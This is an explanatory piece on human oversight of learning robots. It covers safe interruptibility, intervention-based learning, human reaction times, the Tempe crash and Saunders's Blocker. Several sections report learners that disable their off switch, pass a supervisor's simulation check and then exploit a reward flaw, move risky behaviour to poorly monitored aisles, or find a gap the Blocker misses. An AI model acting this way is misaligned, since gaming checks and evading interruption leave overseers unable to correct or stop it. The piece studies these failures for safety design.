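Q-learning is protected only if the log records what the robot actually did. If the log records "carry a box, reward 0" for every wet trip, the estimate for carrying falls to 0.5, and Q-learning also keeps the robot indoors. Ending the attempt when someone stops the robot causes a similar problem, because the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a reinforcement learner receives less reward when someone cuts a trial short.

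### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa apply when the number of states is finite, every state can be reached from every other, and the robot stores a separate value for each action in each state. Rewards must be bounded, and the updates to these values must shrink at a suitable rate. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state, however often people interrupt it, while the share of random actions falls towards zero.

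The last condition is why the definition lets θₜ start below 1. If a supervisor always stopped the robot at the same door, the robot could never learn what was on the other side. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, on the nth visit to a state the robot explores with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with the same probability, so it does both with probability 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot keeps trying every action.

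Under that schedule, the robot would ignore one interruption in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. That may be tolerable when the interruption keeps a robot out of the rain, but not when it protects a picker. A warehouse robot has to obey every time, so it learns nothing from experience about actions that the supervisor always blocks.

Suppose the box collector's estimate for "forward" is 5.0 when a picker kneels in the aisle, and the supervisor always substitutes "wait". If the log records only "wait", nothing directly lowers the estimate for "forward", and the policy may select it again the next day. Safe interruptibility preserves what the robot learns from its reward, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified that reward correctly. If the reward doesn't account for people, a safely interruptible robot may need its supervisor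 indefinitely.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The robot should plan for these, for example by not starting a job it can't finish before the shutdown.

### Which algorithms ignore an override?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the problem by adding a function to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task's states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. The function, P(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the robot's policy is π. With no override, this equals π(a | s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation. It also covers worn motors and other faults that change an action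 after the policy has selected it.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms: Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the learned policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. Evolution strategies are a form of evolutionary search that ranks policies by total reward. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without any override. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies look for the policy that earns the most reward with the override in place, even if that policy gets round the override.

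In the main experiment, the program chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and one time in ten it gets the task it did not choose. In the simulated task, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the program acts in the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program loses 3 points. The table shows the policies that each algorithm reached in all 100 training runs and the average reward each policy earns under these rules.

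| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Completing both tasks as intended would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that by producing a policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw where it yields the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the worst scorers, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, arguably preferable because they leave the faulty reward visible to the supervisor.

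Experiments in two small grid worlds showed the downside of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor could stop the program unless the program first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made later actions erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides can ignore damage to the robot for the same reason.

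Engineers can separate the two cases by choosing which command to record. If a worn wheel makes the robot drift left on the command "forward", the log should contain "forward", so that the robot learns what that command now does. If a supervisor replaces "forward" with "wait", the log should contain "wait".

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, so these results also show an exception to the simple rule that off-policy methods ignore overrides and on-policy methods adapt to them. Some current robot methods work similarly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot arms from interventions, estimates the value of the next state using actions from the current policy rather than the person's actions. In principle, that should keep later overrides out of the estimate, but the proofs apply to learners that store values in tables, not to the neural networks that robots use. *Interruption-Aware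 Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones, treats the framework as the closest formal description of the overrides it examines.

### Interrupting one robot can mislead another

In a fleet, a robot can learn from interruptions that happen to its neighbours. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward by going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, although nobody ever interrupts it. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

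As a second example, suppose two robots have to lift a long pallet together and earn 1 point only if both go to the same end. Robot B prefers the right end, and its supervisor's interruptions also send it there. It goes left only if nobody interrupts it, it explores, and its random choice is "left". If B explores 20 per cent of the time and is never interrupted, robot A earns a reward on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of its attempts to go left. If B's supervisor interrupts 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 1 per cent. Robot A's estimate of the value of going left therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts robot B.

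El Mhamdi and colleagues adapt the definition of safe interruptibility to several learners and prove that Q-learning meets it if each robot learns the value of every combination of the fleet's actions. But ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations to learn. Robots that learn only about their own actions don't meet the definition unless each one receives a signal whenever any robot in the fleet is being interrupted and leaves those steps out of its training data.

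Deleting every step in which any robot is interrupted discards a lot of data in a large fleet. If people interrupt each of 100 robots 1 per cent of the time, independently, at least one robot is being interrupted in 63 per cent of steps. The deletion also has to be limited to the interrupted steps. Suppose the box collector drives down an aisle 100 times, and on ten of those drives it approaches a person and the supervisor takes over. Deleting those ten drives entirely would leave 90 records of a clear aisle and none of the robot approaching a person. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that neural networks may cause further problems by fitting too closely to the situations that interruptions push the robots into.

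### Penalising interventions on purpose

Some researchers want the robot to learn from being interrupted. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the supervisor's interventions as the only reward signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action that leads to the penalised step ten steps later has a value of about −0.60, so the robot can learn to change course well before the supervisor would intervene.

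They argue that people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A car that copied a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision would learn to brake late. A car that learned to avoid interventions would instead have to avoid the situations that lead to them. The supervisor can therefore steer clumsily, as long as the decision to intervene is sound.

Luo, Dong and colleagues used programs of known skill as supervisors in simulation. The table gives results for each task, averaged over a strong, a middling and a weak supervisor. The first row shows success rates in per cent. The other rows show scores on a scale where 100 equals a reference expert's performance.

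| Task | RLIF, well-judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Two-legged walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| One-legged hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 51.3 |

The advantage was greatest with weak supervisors. In the walking task, a supervisor that scored only about 20 produced a policy that scored 102.9, compared with 20.1 for the best DAgger variant. But a separate and much better judge determined when the supervisor intervened. When that judge was also poor, the policy's score fell to 33.6.

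A person then supervised a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, including resets, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 tests. It also unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 tests.

People do not always intervene the way RLIF needs. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms and found that they typically stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, not after a single bad action. The penalised action was therefore often no worse than the ones around it. When four people trained robots in a later experiment, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. Supervisors protecting a picker may well react to single actions more often than people waiting for an arm to finish a task, but Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test this.

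*Q-OIL* does the opposite of RLIF by adding a bonus to the steps that the human controls. Done carelessly, this teaches the robot to get into trouble. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the usual update would raise the estimated value of the action that triggered the takeover by about 0.48. HIL-SERL has a related problem in that it overestimates values after long, successful takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep two value estimates. One learns from the task reward alone. The other adds the bonus to the corrected step but takes the value of all later steps from the first, so the bonus does not pass back to the mistake. With a single estimate, success fell as they raised the bonus. On a task in which a two-armed robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, *Q-OIL* succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and the best competing method in none.

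### Caution, idleness or hiding from the supervisor

A policy can avoid every intervention without doing anything useful. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander under a supervisor that stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. When trained with RLIF, a method that learns from interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

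Pronovost and colleagues explain the failure by considering the set of policies that cause the fewest interventions. This set contains only the ideal policy if the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the ideal action, but it contains many policies if the supervisor reacts to just one kind of danger, and RLIF has no other reward to distinguish them. Interventions are informative when even the worst policy in the set does the task nearly as well as the best.

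This helps explain why RLIF could succeed on the robot arm. Its operator intervened when the arm seemed to be performing poorly, so doing nothing would also have brought a penalty. A warehouse safety supervisor intervenes when the robot endangers someone and has no reason to intervene while it waits at the packing table. If the robot is penalized only for interventions, waiting there all day is therefore an optimal policy.

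One remedy is to keep the new policy close to an earlier one that already has some skill at the task. Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, penalises both interventions and departures from the earlier policy. It landed the craft and also worked better when interventions came late. Delay matters for RLIF because the penalty falls on the step just before the intervention. If a supervisor takes two seconds to react and the robot acts ten times a second, 20 actions separate the mistake from the penalised step, and the later ones receive more blame. However, RIFT barely improved an earlier policy that had learned only from interventions, and all the supervisors were simulated.

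Another remedy is to keep the task reward and limit the penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises several steps before an intervention, the last one most heavily. It penalises only the first few interventions in each attempt, so that the total does not outweigh the reward for success. The size of the penalty matters for the box collector, whose delivery is again worth 4.9 points by the short route behind a picker and 3.6 by the longer one. Suppose the supervisor takes over on one in five trips by the short route and never on the longer one. A penalty above 6.5 points makes the robot choose the longer route, which is the caution the designers want. If a pallet blocks the longer route, a penalty above 24.5 points makes the robot stop delivering.

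A robot can also reduce interventions by going where the supervisor sees less. Suppose it passes too close to pickers 100 times a day in an aisle with good cameras, and the supervisor intervenes 90 times. In another aisle with poor cameras, the supervisor would notice only ten of the 100. If the robot moves all its close passes to the second aisle, interventions fall by 89 per cent while the danger stays the same. Langlois and Everitt list hiding from oversight among the behaviours an algorithm may learn if it adapts to overrides, and they mention a program that learned to defeat an automated blocker. A robot that loses reward when people interrupt it may gain from preventing the interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for stop mechanisms that an AI agent cannot tamper with.

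A company could detect a robot's shift from supervised to unsupervised aisles by using fixed scanners to count how often it passes close to people, whether or not anyone is watching. If interventions fall but close passes do not, the robot has learned to avoid the supervisor rather than to keep its distance from people.

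## Can a person react in time and keep paying attention?

An intervention prevents an injury only if the robot stops or turns away before it reaches the person. The supervisor has to notice the danger, decide to act and operate a control, and the robot then needs room to brake. On a busy warehouse floor, there may be only a metre or two of space.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

The stopping distance is

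d = v·(t_human + t_link) + v²/2a

The robot's speed is v, its deceleration when braking is a, the supervisor's reaction time is t_human, and t_link is the total delay as the picture and the command pass through cameras, computers and the network. The first term is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and the second is the braking distance.

Suppose the two delays add up to one second and the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 1.5 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 2.25 metres. At 0.25 metres per second, it stops in about 0.27 metres. Reducing the speed to a sixth reduces the stopping distance to less than an eighth, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The table also gives distances for a two-second delay, roughly the reaction time of the operator in the Sirius experiment.

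| Speed | Distance with a 1-second delay | Distance with a 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m | 1.08 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.33 m | 2.33 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.25 m | 3.75 m |

At the blind corner described earlier, the robot and the picker see each other when each is 1.5 metres from the corner. With a one-second delay, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second reaches the corner just as it begins to brake. It would have to approach at no more than about 1.1 metres a second to stop before the corner.

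Engineers who test whether a person can stop a real robot in time should measure the robot's position after it has stopped completely. *CALM* (2026), an experiment in which people pressed a mouse button to halt an approaching robot, used that measure. The distance at the moment of the press would have left out how far the robot moved during the link delay and braking.

### Why people teach robot arms at 250 millimetres a second

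Industry has long used low speeds to protect people who must work close to a moving robot. A programmer teaching an arm its movements often stands within its reach, where a fence can't protect them. OSHA's guide for workplace inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, recommends a speed of 250 millimetres a second or less during teaching, to make contact less likely and injuries less severe.

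The programmer also holds a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the programmer keeps the switch in its middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze harder, since a frightened person may do either. The programmer can react faster because they don't have to find a button.

The same speed limit appeared in a 1986 US standard cited by OSHA (1987), but there was little evidence for it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) called it "clearly arbitrary" in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, and contrasted it with a Japanese limit of 140 millimetres a second, which came from an experiment. Participants in that experiment pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button.

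The Japanese researchers allowed for slower reactions by adding two standard deviations, which gave a reaction time of 1.42 seconds. At 140 millimetres a second, the arm moves about 20 centimetres in that time. They assumed a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm, so this speed just avoids contact. At 250 millimetres a second, the arm would move about 35 centimetres and could hit the programmer. The safety of the higher limit therefore depends partly on the enabling switch and on the lower force of a slow impact.

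### What makes people react faster or slower

Helander and colleagues divide reaction time into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving a hand to the control. They tested nine men aged 20 to 60, who watched a robot arm repeat a movement 20 to 30 times and hit an emergency button whenever it went past its target. When the arm moved at 15 centimetres a second, the men took about 0.40 seconds to react and it overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres a second, they reacted in about 0.25 seconds, because faster motion was easier to notice, but the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres.

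These times are close to the best that a supervisor could achieve, because the men had practised, knew that overruns would happen and had nothing else to do. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested five students and four industrial workers under less favourable conditions. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when they were also doing a more demanding task, when the light was dim or when the motion began at the edge of their vision. Raising the light level above 100 lux made no further difference. Beauchamp recommended limiting a robot's speed to 170 millimetres a second when people work near it without a switch that stops it on release.

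The hand movement alone can take a significant part of the time. Helander and colleagues estimate it with Fitts' law:

t = I·log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away, the logarithm is 3, so the movement takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 32 to 54 centimetres. A supervisor whose hand already rests on the button avoids most of this delay.

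Deciding whether to stop the robot can take longer than perceiving the danger or making the movement, because stopping has a downside. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the supervisor should stop the robot whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in 1,000. But if a manager's complaints make each needless stop feel 50 times worse, the supervisor may wait until the chance is about one in 20. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can have this effect.

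*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes an operator's hesitation in a workshop where dancers moved with robot arms. Each robot arm had an operator who watched it with a hand over a red stop button. In one recording, an operator shifted her gaze to follow a descending robot arm, and eight seconds later the dancer drew both arms inwards and glanced at her. The operator pressed the button after another nine seconds, when the robot arm came close to the dancer's thigh. She said afterwards that she had worried about spoiling the dance and had not been sure that she had pressed the button properly.

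### Dangers that begin hours before the injury

A fast reaction cannot prevent every injury. Suppose the box collector leaves a heavy box on the edge of a stack at ten in the morning, and the box falls on a packer at three in the afternoon. The box takes about 0.6 seconds to fall two metres. The supervisor could have prevented the injury by correcting the stack in the morning, when nobody was standing near it and nothing looked urgent.

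A badly stacked box calls for a different kind of supervision than a collision does. A supervisor has to act within a second or two to prevent a collision. They have hours to spot a bad stack, but they need to know how boxes should sit and be able to see the far edge. Stopping the robot does not remove the danger, because the box stays where it is. A company can deal with such dangers through regular inspections by someone who does not have to watch the robot at the same time.

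### How attention declines

People become worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, the decline typically begins within 15 minutes, and after as little as 8 minutes when the task is very demanding, whereas a supervisor's shift lasts for hours.

Having little to do also slows people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to monitor a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers watched four flight readings and pressed a key to judge each significant change the autopilot made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer intervals and did not respond to about 10 per cent of the changes.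 They also looked around the display less after long intervals and as the session went on.

The study was small and used an aircraft panel, so its results may not apply to a warehouse. But its longest interval was about a minute and a half, while the supervisor of a competent robot may wait hours for a dangerous movement. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* reports a related effect in brain recordings. Activity linked to monitoring weakened the longer people supervised an automated system.

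Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons to automate interventions, although they did not measure either. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* points out, however, that the main international standards for collaborative robots treat an operator's abilities as constant. An engineer who measures a supervisor's reaction time at the start of a shift and uses it to set the robot's speed may therefore leave too small a safety margin by the end of the shift.

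### Trusting a robot that rarely fails

Attention also depends on how often the robot goes wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as a system becomes more reliable. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar effect when machines took over more of a task. People's workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over after a failure.

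As a learning robot improves, its supervisor may come to trust it and pay less attention, which can put the people around it at greater risk. Suppose the robot makes 50 dangerous movements a week early in training and an alert supervisor catches 96 per cent of them, so two get through. Later it makes only ten a week, but the less attentive supervisor catches only 70 per cent, so three get through.

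Experience with a robot can also make supervisors wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Their screen showed a map, the robot's camera images and its planned path. They could help once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they stepped in, so the researchers could compare their timing.

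The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users. Novices responded to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot stalling near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only five users were experienced and the statistical test seems to have treated each person's four attempts as independent.

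Waiting was often sensible in that experiment, since a stuck robot may free itself and nobody was in the tunnel, but it could be dangerous in a warehouse. A supervisor who has seen the box collector swerve around pickers a hundred times may expect it to swerve again. By the time the supervisor can tell that it won't, it may be too close to a picker to stop in time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its driving software on the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The times in the table come from the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

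| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

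The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

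The company had relied on the operator while removing other protection. Its software discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it never predicted her path correctly. After recognising the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid false alarms and let the operator take over. It then did not brake hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking when a collision could no longer be prevented. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

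About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. That is plausible, but the operator streamed video throughout the trip and did not simply lose concentration gradually while trying to monitor the system. The distraction is as much evidence of poor management as of the limits of human attention.

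A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second is travelling at less than a tenth of the car's speed and needs far less room to stop, but the time available to react may be similar because people are much closer. If a picker stepped out three metres ahead, the robot would reach them in two seconds. Pickers cross the robot's path all day, which may keep its supervisor more alert than a driver on a familiar route, such as the Tempe route that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

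In other ways, the warehouse supervisor's job is harder. The Tempe operator sat in the car, with a direct view of the road and the controls within reach, while a remote supervisor has to rely on cameras and a network. If the robot also updates its policy while in service, the supervisor may not know which of its past behaviors to still expect.

### Watching from a distance

Supervising remotely adds a delay in each direction. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, t_link is half a second. If the supervisor takes one second to react and the robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, this delay raises the stopping distance from 2.25 to 3 metres. A short average delay doesn't rule out occasional long ones. If the picture freezes for three seconds, the robot can travel 4.5 metres before the supervisor sees anything new.

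The camera may also fail to show the person. Suppose the robot and a picker approach a crossing at right angles, both moving at 1.5 metres a second and starting the same distance from it. The picter stays 45 degrees to one side of the robot's direction of travel until they collide. A forward camera with a 70-degree view covers only 35 degrees on each side, so the picker never appears on the screen, even without racks in the way. If the robot travels at half that speed and the two would still meet, the angle grows to about 63 degrees, so the supervisor needs a wider view even though the robot can stop sooner.

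A company that employs remote supervisors will want each of them to watch several robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot arms learning four tasks, estimates that one operator overseeing ten robots would spend between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of their time intervening, depending on the task. The researchers measured how long a person spent intervening while one robot collected data, then multiplied by ten.

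This suggests that one person could easily help ten robots, but the estimate is calculated from experiments with single robots. As the researchers point out, the averages don't limit how many alerts could come at once or how long a robot could wait for help. In the most demanding task, each robot needed a person about 3.1 per cent of the time. If the robots needed help independently of one another, then at any moment while the operator was helping one, there would be about a 25 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine also needed help.

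The estimate also counts only the time spent intervening, not the time spent watching that made those interventions possible. If a supervisor looks at ten screens in turn for two seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 18 seconds at a time, long enough to travel 27 metres at 1.5 metres a second. Even with two robots, each can travel three metres between glances. The estimate therefore supports sharing an operator for task assistance, but not having one person guard several robots that move among people.

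Researchers have begun to study how operators divide their attention. In *Attune* (2026), participants had their gaze recorded while they watched several robots and were asked afterwards what had drawn it. The patterns varied from person to person, so a screen layout that suits one supervisor may not suit another. Supervisors may also have other duties. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants followed a robot on a map and decided how to respond to its alerts while checking photographs of objects it had detected. Beauchamp's results suggest that such extra work would delay a supervisor's reaction to a sudden movement.

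### Design choices that help the supervisor

Reducing speed has the most predictable effect, but it makes trips longer. At 0.25 metres a second, a 30-metre trip takes two minutes instead of 20 seconds. A company could use the lowest speeds only for early training, blind corners and places close to people. Slower movement also startles people less, and a startled picker may jump into the robot's path. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) used an experiment with 29 people to model how often involuntary movements occur at different robot speeds and distances. They built a controller that slows the robot when such movements become too likely. In a validation experiment, the controller prevented involuntary movements in five cases out of six.

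Controls should be simple enough to use without thought. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) found that letting people correct a service robot with a single button reduced their burden and anxiety. However, some users did not press the button because they never noticed the robot's mistake. Supervisors also need to practice with the real control so they know how it feels when it works. Regular tests might reveal a faulty control, such as the emergency stop that failed in May 2019.

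An enabling switch that the supervisor must hold would stop the robot if they walked away or collapsed, but it would not show that they were paying attention. Railways have long used pedals and buttons that drivers must operate to confirm that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to respond automatically even when they have become less alert and less aware of the situation.

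Rotating staff deals with fatigue more directly. After the Tempe crash, Uber's test group returned to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a manager when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Vigilance typically begins to decline within 15 minutes, so warehouse supervisors probably need turns much shorter than four hours. Each change of supervisor should include a brief handover, because the new person won't know what the robot has just been doing.

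Frequent small tasks might also help, since the volunteers who watched the autopilot reacted faster when they had to respond often. But the tasks should require the supervisor to look at the robot. Checking stock lists between alerts would keep the supervisor busy but draw their eyes away from it. A test team could instead occasionally send a padded dummy into a closed aisle and record how quickly the supervisor stopped the robot.

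Finally, the robot can display what it will do next. A planned path on the supervisor's screen, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, lets the supervisor see a bad turn before the robot makes it. If the box collector displayed each movement one second in advance, a supervisor with a total delay of one second could block the movement before it began. But the robot would then be acting on information a second old, and a picker might have stepped out since.

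Many learned policies also have no long plan to display. The box collector chooses one action every half-second, so its screen could show only the next half-second of movement unless another program predicted the rest. The computer would have to pick any random exploratory action before updating the screen, or the robot might turn left while the screen showed an arrow pointing straight ahead.

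## Can a machine learn to do the watching?

A supervisor's attention begins to fade within about 15 minutes, but a robot may need watching for as long as it keeps learning, so researchers have tried to automate some of the watching. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained a program to copy a person's vetoes. Later systems decide when to call a person, or correct the robot themselves. Most of these detect that a robot is failing at its task, which is different from detecting that it is about to hurt someone.

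### Copying a person's vetoes

Saunders and colleagues tested their scheme on three Atari video games. It had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched the learning program play a slowed-down game and vetoed every catastrophic action. The computer stored each screen image, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.
2. The game paused while a neural network, which they called the Blocker, learned from these records to predict the person's vetoes.
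3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the program went on learning at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any action that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the box collector's "forward" scores 0.4 when a picker kneels in front of it and 0.1 in an empty aisle. A threshold of 0.3 blocks "forward" only when the picker is there, while a threshold of 0.05 also blocks it in the empty aisle, so the robot can't move forward in either case. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the program can learn the task.

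Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the program must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A change of course at the last moment is enough to prevent each of these, so the person supervising needed no skill at the game. The experiment did not include harder, delayed dangers, such as a badly stacked box that falls hours later.

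Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But at one catastrophe per 10,000 decisions, a robot making two decisions a second would still have one about every 83 minutes.

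The Pong Blocker also worked on programs other than the one it had learned from. It stopped every catastrophe even when the researchers attached it to a program they had trained to seek out catastrophes. A company might therefore be able to reuse one watcher for many versions of a policy. But the danger in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, and dangers to people are far more varied.

### A penalty without a veto

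For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained programs that received a penalty for each catastrophe, without anyone blocking their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the program could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than those with no oversight, but they never stopped completely.

There were two likely explanations. The policy chose its actions partly at random, so it might have picked a bad one by chance. Or it might have forgotten what it had learned about the danger. To test these, the researchers took a program that had mastered Pong and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophic action, which the Blocker then stopped. They switched off the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives the average number of attempts per game.

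| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in the actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the program was still learning, removing the randomness did not reduce its attempts at the catastrophic action. Only switching off the learning reduced them, which suggests that the program was forgetting. As the network kept updating, the probability it assigned to that action swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

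So a supervisor can't safely leave just because a learning robot has stopped proposing dangerous actions. The Blocker has an advantage here, because Saunders and colleagues kept it fixed after training, so it could not forget what it had learned while the program it watched kept changing.

### The program that found a gap

An early Blocker for Road Runner failed. Programs often learn to die on purpose in this game, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until 16 million frames had passed. The death rate then rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight. The program had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the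 rest of the game, which is probably why the Blocker did not detect the danger.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found labeling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

It is encouraging that so little work made so much difference. But a program that copies a person's vetoes also copies the person's oversights. If a tired supervisor misses a kneeling picker, that moment is labeled safe. The researchers found their mistakes only after the deaths had increased. In a warehouse, someone would have to check the labels before the Blocker takes over.

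### Why a safer robot makes the watcher more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The time a person spends labelling (C) is the time needed to judge one observation (t), multiplied by the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one (ρ) and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (N). In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

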